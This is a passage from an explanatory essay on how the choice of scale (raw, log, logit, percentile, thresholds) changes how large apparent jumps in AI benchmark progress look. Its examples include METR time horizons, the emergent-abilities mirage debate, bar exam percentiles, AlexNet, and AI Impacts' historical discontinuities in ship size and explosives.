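| 0.1 | 90% | 82% | 4.1 million hours |
| 0 | 90% | 90% | infinite |

A model that is no worse at long tasks than at short ones has no length at which its success falls to 50%. This is true even if the model makes errors. The model in the bottom row, for example, fails one task in ten. Ord's coordinate singularity is a slightly narrower case, because it required an error rate of zero.

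The argument has some intuitive support, because people define a task's length by how long a competent person takes to finish it. An AI that kept up with competent people at every length would therefore have no finite horizon. On this account, the horizon becomes infinite at roughly human skill, so it must grow without limit just below that level, whether it is measured in minutes or log minutes. Years of progress would then look explosive on either scale, even though success on 100-hour tasks was rising by modest steps.

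The evidence that this is happening is mixed. For models up to March 2025, an exponential fit METR's data better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. Skilled people also fall short of the ideal on METR's suite, where their own horizon, measured the same way, is about an hour and a half. In the rough fit to OpenAI's figures, s falls from 0.69 to 0.46 in seven months, which is consistent with the argument, but two points are too few to justify extrapolating it to zero.

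### How much computation an old recipe would need

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a poor measure of capability because two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in ability. A better measure is how much more compute a developer using older algorithms and data would need to match a new model.

If a new recipe produces a model with 10²⁵ operations, and the old recipe needs 10²⁶ to produce one with the same score, the new recipe is worth a tenfold increase in compute. Rescaling the index cannot change this result, because two models with equal scores will still have equal scores on any other scale. Loftus compared forgetting curves in the same way, using days instead of operations.

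In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompts or access to tools, by the increase in training compute that would give the same benefit. They called this the compute-equivalent gain and found that it was more than fivefold for most of the improvements.

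Developers rarely train an old recipe at the size needed to match a new one, since they would rather spend the money on the new one. The gain therefore usually has to be extrapolated, and the result depends on the scale used for the scores. Suppose the old recipe scored 60, 70 and 80% with 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations, and the new one scores 90% with 10²⁵. On the raw scale, the old recipe gains 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so the new recipe is worth a factor of 10. On the logit scale, the old recipe gains an average of 0.49 for each tenfold increase and needs another 0.81, so the new recipe is worth a factor of 45. If the old recipe would level off at 85%, no amount of compute would be enough and the gain would be infinite.

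Ho and colleagues extrapolated with a straight line. Using the capability scores from their index, they assumed

C = k × ln F + b

where F is the training compute, k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the recipe. If a new recipe raises b by Δb, the compute needed for any given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). To estimate k, they needed models that differed in compute but shared a recipe. They had enough data for three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each, and got values of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12.

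With the average k of 0.168, and b rising by about 0.3 a year at the frontier, the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year. Estimates for single model families, with their error ranges, ran from 1 (no improvement in recipes) to 50 times a year. The range is this wide mostly because k appears in an exponent. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the low value from LLaMA 3.1 but had no strong reason to drop it. They also warned that better algorithms might change k itself, in which case a recipe would help more at one scale of training than at another.

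The estimate for a single advance varies just as widely. The gap of 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5 equals a 190-fold increase in compute if k is 0.20 and a 6,300-fold increase if k is 0.12. But k doesn't affect how many years of progress an advance represents, because with a straight-line fit the logarithm of equivalent compute is C ÷ k plus a constant, which is a linear rescaling of the index. The step from o1 to GPT-5 equals about one year of progress on Ho and colleagues' index, so it also equals about one year in log compute for any value of k. Converting the index into compute this way therefore gives no independent check on the size of a jump, which would require training the old recipe at the larger scale.

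### How well hours and the index agree

Hours offer a more independent check, because METR's stopwatch data don't enter the index. Ho and colleagues took the models with a measured time horizon, fitted a line on a random 60% of them and tested it on the rest. The result was

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85, which means that the index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The median for single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. On the published ECI scale the formula works out at one doubling for every 4.3 points, close to Epoch AI's rule of thumb of 5.

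This table compares the formula with the horizons METR had published for the same models by the end of 2025.

| Model | Capability score | Horizon from the formula | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 56 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 minutes | 86 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 94 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 138 minutes |

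The formula agrees well with METR's estimates overall, since it is never off by more than a factor of about 2 across horizons that span a factor of 25. It agrees poorly on steps between neighbouring models. It puts o3's horizon at 2.5 times that of Opus 4, while METR's estimates are only 9% apart. Most disputes about jumps concern steps of this size.

The fit also cannot show which scale has equal units. The index would form a straight line against log hours if capability were linear in the index and hours grew exponentially with capability, but also if capability were linear in hours and the index compressed it logarithmically. The fit therefore supports the log axis only for someone who already believes the index has equal units.

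Small errors in the index also become large errors in hours. When Ho and colleagues extended the frontier trend to October 2028, they estimated a horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The formula gives a finite horizon for every finite score, so if horizons can become infinite at about human skill, the line must eventually bend upward.

### Bits per token

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss on each token, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it gave to that token. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of 1/8 gives 3 bits, so a model that averages 3 bits per token predicts as well as one that always chooses among eight equally likely options. The average loss is also the number of bits per token that an ideal compression program would need to store the text using the model's predictions.

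Loss is appealing because measuring it requires no exam questions or human testers, and it usually falls smoothly as training compute grows. Comparing the losses of models that split text into tokens differently requires a common unit, such as bits per character. A loss of three bits per token is 0.75 bits per character if tokens average four characters, and 1 bit per character if they average three.

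Zero bits is a true zero, but no model can reach it, because text is partly unpredictable. It may be more sensible to measure the excess over the best possible loss, but nobody knows exactly what that is. Suppose the best model's loss falls from 3.0 to 2.5 bits in one year and to 2.2 in the next. Measured by the logarithm of the loss, the second year brought 0.7 times as much progress as the first. If the best possible loss is 2.0 bits, the excess fell from 1.0 to 0.5 to 0.2, and the logarithm of the excess gives a ratio of 1.3. If the best possible loss is 1.0 bit, the ratio is 0.8.

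The greater problem is that loss averages over every token, and most tokens have little to do with what people want from a model. For example, a 1,000-token solution to an engineering problem might end in a five-token answer. A weak model that gives each token of the answer a probability of 1/4 gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts. A strong model gives each of the five a probability of 1. Its loss on the answer is 10 bits lower, or 0.01 bits per token averaged over the whole text. A model that got slightly better at guessing the names in news stories might lower its average loss by ten times as much and still fail to solve the engineering problem.

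Training a model to follow instructions can raise its loss on ordinary web pages, because it learns to write like an assistant, but most users find it far more helpful afterwards. And if some skills appear only once loss falls below a particular level, as researchers have proposed, then a drop of a tenth of a bit just above that level and the same drop just below it can't be equal gains in capability.

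## The view that thresholds and human percentiles are the right scales

Prediction loss gives credit for every token, but people who use a model usually want to know whether it completed the task. A ten-character password with nine correct characters doesn't work. On one view, a capability score should therefore change when the practical consequences do, even if that makes steady improvement look sudden. Pass/fail scoring shows when a model starts to complete a task, and a human percentile shows when it starts to outperform people.

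### Ten tokens in a row

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the grader accepts only an exact match. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all 10 right | Chance of getting all 100 right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.01 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | below 0.0001 |
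| 0.90 | 0.35 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

If these four models had been released a year apart, the last would represent 0.6 years of progress in token accuracy and 3.2 years in ten-token exact match. The stretch ratio of 5.4 comes entirely from the marking rule. On a log scale both measures give 0.5 years, because one is a power of the other.

Longer answers make the rise later and steeper. A model needs a token accuracy of 93% to get half of its ten-token answers right, and 99.3% to get half of its hundred-token answers right. Tests with few questions also hide the early part of the rise. The weakest model in the table gets about one ten-token answer in 165 right, so on a test of 100 questions it would score zero more often than not.

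The formula holds only if errors are independent. But a model that either knows a method or doesn't will tend to get whole answers right or wrong. In the extreme case, 60% accuracy on tokens means 60% accuracy on answers, and the sharp rise disappears.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 several groups noticed that some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. On a set of arithmetic problems, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump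 at 68 billion.

The Word in Context test, in which a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how such jumps could mislead forecasters. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected the model's design was to blame. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and 540 billion parameters, later beat chance.

Wei and colleagues themselves warned that exact match might make many small improvements look like one sudden gain. On six emergent tasks, they found that the prediction loss was already improving while the scores were still near zero or chance. But they thought the metric was at best a partial explanation, because they also found jumps on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice and errors can't compound over a chain of tokens.

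A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned the warning into a general explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They proposed that token accuracy improves smoothly with model size, and that researchers create the jumps by choosing metrics that distort this improvement. To test this, they had four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance on the longer answers jumped. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct an answer, the improvement looked gradual. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on exact match.

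GPT-3 results on three-digit addition show how much the scoring rule can matter. Models with 6 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters got 1%, 8% and 80% of sums right. Accuracy rose by 21 points per tenfold increase in size between the first two models and by 64 points between the last two, so progress seems to speed up. If each answer has three digits and the errors are independent, the accuracy per digit was 22%, 43% and 93%. By that measure, progress slowed from 64 points per tenfold increase to 44.

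Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that was the source of many of the claimed jumps. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities there appeared under one of two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives full marks if the model's most probable option is right. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the tasks used those metrics. A more direct test used the LaMDA models. On tasks where their scores had jumped under the multiple-choice grade, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

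Researchers have also produced jumps on purpose. They trained small networks of increasing size to compress and rebuild images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reaches a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. It argues that some reported emergent abilities seem to be products of the analysis, not that language models can't have such abilities. Its GPT-3 test also included no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so a smooth line across that gap is little evidence of how performance changes within it.

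### Jumps under smoother scoring

In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) find several faults in the work that attributes sudden jumps to exact-match scoring. They doubt that edit distance measures skill at arithmetic. The sum 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and an answer of 2724 is wrong by 7,000 but needs only one token changed. This is a fair objection to edit distance, but it is less damaging to the claim that exact-match scoring produced the jump, which only requires that some quantity underlying the score changes smoothly.

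They also object to a chart that puts accuracy on a log axis, where a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks like one more even step. A log axis shrinks late gains, so each side accurately describes what its own chart shows. The choice of axis also affects the "emergence score" that Schaeffer and colleagues used to pick out jumps, which divides the whole range of scores by the median step between neighbouring models. Berti and colleagues note that scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90% give an emergence score of only 8.5, far below the cutoff of 100 that they attribute to the earlier paper. On a log scale the same four models get 4.2, and perfectly even progress across four models would give 3.

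Other researchers looked for jumps that smoother scoring doesn't remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training on 12 sets of questions. On eight sets, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exams and maths word problems, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats (3.2 bits) per token, and then improved. Models of all three sizes followed the same curve, so the turning point depended on the loss and hardly at all on model size.

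Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with continuous metrics. The probability that a model gave to the right option stayed flat and then rose at the same point. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this wasn't progress on the task. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in a randomly chosen option gets an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better). A model that gives each option 25% gets 0.75. A model can therefore halve its Brier score by spreading its confidence evenly, without learning any answers.

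The curve in this result turns sharply but has no gap, since performance climbed gradually after the turning point. Rescaling can't remove the flat part, but the flat part may not reflect what the models knew. One of the two exams was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and later research traced the jump on it largely to models learning to answer in the required format. A continuous metric doesn't avoid this problem if it also measures the probability of the letter A, B, C or D.

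Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, suspected that progress can look sudden partly because researchers usually train only one model at each size. Training starts from random values, so two runs with the same size and data can end differently. The team trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that had not. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

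The average score can rise gradually while the typical run's score jumps. Suppose that successful runs score 90% and failed runs 5%, and that 10, 30, 60 and 90% of runs succeed at four successive sizes. The average score climbs from 14 to 31, 56 and 82%, while the typical run scores 5, 5, 90 and 90%. A developer who can afford only one run at each size sees a jump, but the size at which it appears depends on luck.

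The researchers then scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which is a continuous measure, and still found two groups. They also reset the last layers of small Qwen language models to random values and retrained the models on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, with 80 runs per mixture. With 10% MMLU questions, some of the smallest models scored near 0% because they didn't give valid answers, while others reached or passed the 25% expected from guessing. The groups remained distinct under a continuous loss, and the probability that a single-peaked distribution would look so split was below 0.001 in a statistical test.

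This is good evidence that pass/fail marking did not create the two groups. But the groups would disappear if each run's score were replaced with its rank among the 80, because ranks are evenly spaced. The size of the gap between the groups therefore depends on the scale, as it does for two models in a frontier series. The models were also small or partly reset, so the results may not carry over to full training runs at the frontier.

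Berti and colleagues report contrary evidence from larger collections of models. Sun and Wang analysed two sets of public models, 1,186 in one and 4,569 in the other, and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. However, averaging over models with different training recipes would smooth out jumps that occur at a different model size for each recipe. The survey also reports that Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. If the biographies made up too small a share of the text, models memorised essentially none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The transition was sharp in the loss too, which involves no pass/fail marking.

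*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested. The survey adopts a proposal by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell to stop judging emergence from performance curves and look inside the network for a new, simpler mechanism that explains the ability. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, also thinks the dispute over metrics misses the point. Finding such a mechanism would be a discovery about how models work, but it wouldn't show how large the resulting gain was, since a new mechanism can bring a small or a large improvement.

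### Which score matters

The dispute often confuses whether a metric produced a jump with whether that metric is the one people should care about. Wei's reply to the mirage argument in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* mostly concerns the second question. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. Perhaps 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit doesn't help to test whether the model can add, and any rule for doing so would be arbitrary.

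A scoring rule can create a jump that matters, but the jump created by Schaeffer and colleagues' cutoff for reconstructed images doesn't, because nobody needed the images to be exactly that accurate. They say that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that they know of no studies on whether people's judgements have thresholds.

*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a blog post, compares a model gaining an ability to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jumps rises steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply, so the choice of scale depends on which of the two matters. The post accepts that many abilities no longer look emergent when the metric changes, but argues that others still will, because reasoning tasks often require every step to be right.

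A smooth measure is still useful if it helps predict when models will reach a threshold. Suppose three successive models have token accuracies of 60, 70 and 80%. If errors are independent, they get 0.6, 2.8 and 10.7% of ten-token answers right. Extending the trend in token accuracy gives 90% for the next model, and therefore 35% of answers right. Repeating the last gain in answer scores gives only 19%. The first forecast is right if errors stay independent and token accuracy keeps improving steadily.

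Wei agrees that such a forecast would be very significant but had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could make one. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist quoted in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, criticizes the mirage paper for not explaining which metrics will show a jump or when. According to the blog post, forecasting may be hard in practice because, for many real tasks, nobody knows how to split the work into simple steps until someone has solved the task. A commenter in the forum thread *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage* doesn't know what to do with an abstract graph that continues in a straight line without knowing how it relates to concrete tasks.

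The threshold also depends on the user's costs. Suppose a person charges £20 for a task that a model can attempt repeatedly, at £5 per attempt to run and check. The model is cheaper once it succeeds more than a quarter of the time. In the table of ten-token answers, that happens between the second model, which would cost £47 per success, and the third, which would cost £14. If an attempt costs only £1, the threshold falls to 5%, which the second model already exceeds. Someone who can't check the answers at all may have to wait for the fourth model. A threshold scale therefore reflects how a model is used as much as the model itself, and a single index of general capability would have to average over thousands of thresholds. If they were spread widely, the average would probably rise smoothly.

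Pass/fail scales also don't work with the usual way of measuring jumps, which divides the size of a jump by the past rate of progress to get years of progress. If models score 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, the past rate before the first success is zero, so the calculation would require dividing by zero. People who hold the threshold view can still report when a model first passed and how long a rival took to follow, as the ordinalists do.

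### The bar exam in percentiles

Percentiles compare a model with many people, so they don't require choosing a single pass mark. They also have a definite meaning, the share of people the model outperforms. If a model moves from the 10th to the 90th percentile of lawyers on some task, that share has risen ninefold, which may be what an employer or a union wants to know.

The best-known example is the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives scores of 213 out of 400 for GPT-3.5 and 298 for GPT-4, a gain equal to 21% of the scale. It places GPT-3.5 at about the 10th percentile of test takers and GPT-4 at about the 90th, a gain of about 80 percentile points.

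Martínez, in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), checked GPT-4's reported 90th percentile. He found that it was close to right only for the February sitting, which attracts many people who failed in July and score lower than test takers generally. He then compared the same score with other groups.

| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile overall | GPT-4's percentile on the essays |
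|---|---|---|
| A July sitting | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time test takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

Martínez reproduced GPT-4's score on the multiple-choice part but questioned how OpenAI's graders had marked the essays. Even if the total of 298 is right, its percentile can change by more than 40 points depending on the comparison group. The choice of group hardly affects the threshold result, though. Every state that uses the exam passes a score of 298 and fails a score of 213.

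The comparison group can also change over time. If law schools taught better and students' marks rose, an unchanged model's percentile would fall.

### Above the best human

Even with a better comparison group, equal gains in score would not produce equal gains in percentile. Most people score near the average, so a small gain there moves a model past many people, while the same gain near the top moves it past very few. If bar exam marks followed a bell curve, going from the 10th to the 90th percentile would take a gain of 2.56 standard deviations. A second gain of the same size would add less than 10 percentile points, taking the model to just below the 100th percentile.

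The effect on a trend is large. The next table shows an invented series of models whose scores rise by one standard deviation a year on a test where human scores follow a bell curve. The last column gives the rarity of each score as a power of ten, so 3 means that one person in a thousand does as well.

| Year | Standard deviations from the human average | Percentile | Rarity (power of ten) |
|---|---|---|---|
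| 0 | −2 | 2.3 | 0.01 |
| 1 | −1 | 15.9 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0 | 50 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 84.1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 97.7 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 3 | 99.87 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 4 | 99.997 | 4.5 |

At the average rate of the previous five years, the last year's progress would have taken exactly one year when measured in standard deviations, about two and a half days in percentiles, and 2.8 years in rarity. A reader who saw only the percentiles would think AI surged past people in years 2 and 3 and then stopped.

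The second column contains z-scores (also called standard scores), which are the usual fix. They are a linear rescaling of the marks, so they give the same years of progress. Switching to another group changes only the average and the standard deviation, so Martínez's problem no longer affects the measurement of jumps. But z-scores have every fault of the marks, such as a ceiling on the exam or ten marks near the top being harder to gain than ten in the middle.

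Testers sometimes calculate z-scores from percentiles instead, by finding where each percentile falls on a bell curve. This does change the years of progress, because it assumes that ability follows a bell curve. It also fails once a model beats everyone in the comparison group, because the 100th percentile lies infinitely far along the curve.

Zhou and colleagues, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), set the difficulty level of questions by how rare success is in the population. A model's ability then depends on the level of question it can handle, so passing the many people of average ability no longer inflates its progress. Such a scale also has more room at the top than a percentile. If success at each level is ten times as rare as at the one below, questions that only one person in a million can answer are at level 6.

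Rare skills aren't always difficult, though. About half a million people speak Maltese, or one person in 16,000, which would put everyday conversation in Maltese above level 4. Maltese children manage it easily, and a language model may need only enough Maltese text to learn it. A proof that only one mathematician at a large university could find might be at the same level, but few people would call the two achievements equal.

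Rarity is also hard to measure for the hardest questions, where it matters most. Nobody gives frontier maths problems to a random sample of humanity, so researchers have to estimate how many people could solve them. With about eight billion people alive, the tenfold scale ends just below level 10. Questions that no living person can answer have no observed rarity, so any level assigned to them depends on an assumption about how the scale continues.

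## The view that a jump is real if it survives every plausible scale

Each of the scales so far rests on an assumption that somebody rejects. A practical response is to list the scales that a sensible person might choose, measure the advance on all of them, and believe only the conclusions that hold on every one. The list has to be limited, because if it included every monotone transformation, no conclusion about the size of an advance would hold on all of them.

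Economists have tested how much it helps to consider only plausible scales when studying happiness. Surveys ask people to rate their lives on a scale such as 0 to 10, and researchers usually treat the steps between ratings as equal. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) reproduced 73 papers on wellbeing from leading economics journals, with more than 28,000 estimates. If the steps can be any size, about 60% of the results can change sign, so that something that seemed to make people happier seems to make them less happy. If the steps can only be plausible sizes, about 25% of the results can change sign.

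To decide what was plausible, they ran experiments on how people use such scales and found that most deviations from equal steps were small. Under plausible scales, the signs of the estimates were fairly robust, but their relative sizes were not. For example, the amount of income that would make up for being unemployed varied substantially. Years of progress are also a ratio of two sizes, so they are more fragile than signs.

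### AlexNet on six scales

AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A program gets five guesses per image, and its error rate is the share of images for which all five are wrong. The organisers' *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives the winners' error rates as 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012. The runner-up in 2012 had 26.2%, so without AlexNet the 2012 winner would have done slightly worse than the 2011 winner.

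The trend before AlexNet lasted one year, so the years of progress are simply the new gain divided by the previous one:

raw error: (25.8 − 16.4) ÷ (28.2 − 25.8) = 3.9 years

log error: ln(25.8 ÷ 16.4) ÷ ln(28.2 ÷ 25.8) = 5.1 years

inverse error: (1/16.4 − 1/25.8) ÷ (1/25.8 − 1/28.2) = 6.7 years

Subtracting the year that passed gives discontinuities of 2.9, 4.1 and 5.7 years, which AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* rounds to 3, 4 and 6. The table adds three more scales. Its last column uses the 15.3% error rate of another entry by the same team, trained on extra data. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses that figure for AlexNet.

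| Scale | Discontinuity at 16.4% error | Discontinuity at 15.3% error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 2.9 years | 3.4 years |
| Logit | 3.7 years | 4.4 years |
| Log error | 4.1 years | 4.9 years |
| Inverse error | 5.7 years | 7.1 years |
| Inverse square of error | 8.0 years | 10.3 years |
| Inverse cube of error | 11.4 years | 15.2 years |

The table has no separate row for the odds of success because they equal the inverse error minus one, which is a linear rescaling. With an error of 16.4%, AlexNet passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold only on a scale that raises the inverse error to a power of about 2.6 or more. AlexNet was therefore ahead of its trend on every scale here, but was not a ten-year discontinuity on any of the usual ones.

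AI Impacts prefers the log or the inverse of the error rate to the raw error rate because it expects halving a 2% error rate to be harder than going from 50% to 49%, though both remove one percentage point. This is a good reason to reject the raw error rate, but it doesn't limit how much more the halving should count. The halving counts for 34 times as much as going from 50% to 49% on the log scale, 1,225 times as much on the inverse scale and about 1.75 million times as much on the inverse cube. All three scales are consistent with AI Impacts' expectation, so rejecting the inverse cube as absurd requires a rough idea of how much harder the halving should be.

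The result is also more sensitive to the data than to the scale. If the 2011 winner had made errors on 27.0% of images instead of 25.8%, the earlier trend would have been half as steep, and AlexNet's discontinuity on log error would have been 10.5 years. A single year of progress gives a very weak estimate of a trend, and agreement between scales doesn't strengthen it.

### Ships and a scale that ends in infinity

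Whether ship size shows sudden jumps depends on the choice of scale. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) follows the Royal Navy's largest warships from 1637 to 1876. With linear and exponential trends, it finds discontinuities equal to between 10 and 100 years of progress, eleven in tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, and six in displacement, the weight of the ship. With a hyperbolic trend, it finds none larger than ten years.

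The most extreme case was the Great Eastern, a civilian steamship of 22,990 tons launched in 1858. The tonnage of the largest warship had grown from 1,522 in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855, so the Great Eastern's discontinuity can be calculated for several trend shapes.

| Shape of the earlier trend | Scale on which that trend is straight | Discontinuity of the Great Eastern |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | tons | 1,787 years |
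| Exponential | log of tons | 416 years |
| Hyperbolic | −1 ÷ tons | 115 years |
| Steeper hyperbolic | −1 ÷ tons³ | 11 years |

AI Impacts reports both the 416 and the 11, and for displacement it reports 407 and 13. It tried the steeper hyperbola because 1 ÷ tons³ falls in a roughly straight line over time. The inverse cube shrinks the gaps between the largest ships because tonnage rises, whereas it enlarged AlexNet's jump because error rates fall as programs improve.

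The scale −1 ÷ tons³ compresses large tonnages so much that no ship could have been far ahead. An infinitely large ship has a value of zero, and the distance from the 1855 record to zero equals 14.32 years of progress. The Great Eastern covers 14.25 of those years. AI Impacts points out that this trend reaches infinite tonnage in about 1869, and that a discontinuity can't be larger than the time left until then. The scale therefore rules out large jumps near the end of the series, whatever ships the Navy built.

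Later ships provide some evidence about which trend was better. The exponential trend predicted a ship as large as the Great Eastern in the 2270s, and the hyperbolic trend predicted one by 1869. Nobody built a longer ship until 1899 or one with a higher gross tonnage until 1901. That lead of just over 40 years is the same on every scale, but it only partly reflects technical difficulty. The Great Eastern lost money, so other builders had little reason to copy it.

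### An explosive that passes every test

The first nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a jump that survives. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* measures an explosive by its relative effectiveness, the mass of TNT that would give the same blast as one kilogram of it. The figure was about 0.5 for gunpowder in the year 800 and 1.85 for the best chemical explosive in 1942. For Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, it was about 4,500. The published discontinuity of about 7,000 years already assumes an exponential trend, so it is the figure for a log scale:

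1,142 × ln(4,500 ÷ 1.85) ÷ ln(1.85 ÷ 0.5) − 3 = 6,800 years

With a linear trend, the same calculation gives 3.8 million years. AI Impacts also tried an exponential trend that leaves out the early gunpowder figure, and still got more than 3,000 years.

A stricter test is to invert the measure and ask how many kilograms a bomber must carry to deliver the blast of a kilogram of TNT. That figure fell from 2 to 0.54 over eleven centuries and then to 0.0002. It can't fall below zero, which limits the size of any jump on this scale, but the discontinuity is still 420 years. Even on the inverse-cube scale, which nearly eliminated the Great Eastern's jump, Fat Man is 20 years ahead.

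Changing what is measured has a much larger effect. AI Impacts estimates that a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 2014 dollars, while the same energy from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 including a share of development costs. These figures are rough, and the TNT figure covers only the explosive, not the rest of the bomb. They don't show that the first nuclear weapons were cheaper for the same energy. No monotone transformation of blast per kilogram could show this, because such transformations preserve the order of the explosives, and cost puts them in a different order.

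AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this may be because people search hard for improvements in the things they care about most, so they find the small ones, and progress on those measures is smoother. The wider collection of cases fits this explanation. AI Impacts counted 73 discontinuities of ten years or more in 16 trends for product features, such as ship size, but only 2 in the 6 trends closer to a product's purpose, such as the cotton one worker could gin in a day. Six trends is a small sample, and the records vary greatly in length, but the gap is large.

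### Jumps as a share of all progress

The choice of scale matters much less in the average over all 38 trends. The discontinuities that AI Impacts calls large and robust account for an average of 14% of a trend's total progress and 16% of its logarithmic progress. AI Impacts puts the share at 38% among trends that had at least one such discontinuity.

The first two figures are close, which suggests that the importance of large jumps in general doesn't depend much on whether the scale is raw or log. Individual trends can still differ. Fat Man accounts for more than 99.9% of the gain in relative effectiveness since the year 800 on the raw scale and 86% on the log scale. AI Impacts also identified large discontinuities using a trend shape that a researcher had chosen for each case. Measuring the same advances on two scales tests how much they contributed, but doesn't test whether another scale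 would have picked out different ones, which can happen, as the Navy's ships show.

AI Impacts uses "robust" to mean that a point departs clearly from a trend, which doesn't guarantee that it would do so on other scales. AI Impacts says its researchers generally didn't search for better-fitting curves once a line or an exponential seemed acceptable.

### Who decides which scales are plausible

The weak point of this view is its list of plausible scales. Someone who wants to deny a jump can add a scale that shrinks it, and someone who wants to find one can leave that scale out. It isn't enough to admit only scales on which past progress looks steady and treat a departure from that trend as a jump.

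The rule excludes no scale in the case of AlexNet, because there were only two earlier winners and two points lie on a straight line on every scale, including the inverse cube. A longer history does exclude some scales, but a scale that puts past results on a straight line can still have any shape above the previous best result, so those results can't determine how large the new step is. If the researcher chooses the scale after seeing the new point, the rule can make any jump disappear, because some scale will always put that point on the line too.

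Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to advance suddenly, has long made a similar objection to people who expect steady progress. As Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises it, progress may look gradual in retrospect, once people know which metric to graph, but not at the time by the measures they care about. The essay imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its improvement from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper, and its improvement from 66 to 200 transforms society. A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten applies the objection to the Go program AlphaGo, whose progress can look continuous if someone plots only Elo ratings, only inside the company that built it, and only for about four of the 54 years of research on computer Go.

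The objection holds for scales chosen afterwards. It is weaker against a scale fixed beforehand, because such a scale can fail. The ship hyperbola would have failed repeatedly as a forecast. Fitted to the records of 1637 and 1682, it reaches infinity in about 1773. With the 1756 record as the endpoint, the date moves to 1839, with the 1804 record to 1850, and with the 1855 record to 1869. In 1876, after all these dates had passed, the Navy's largest ship measured only 8,946 tons.

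ImageNet allows a similar test. Suppose three people in 2012 each chose a scale and used it to project the average pace from 2010 to 2012 forward. The actual figure for 2013 comes from the organisers, and the later ones from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

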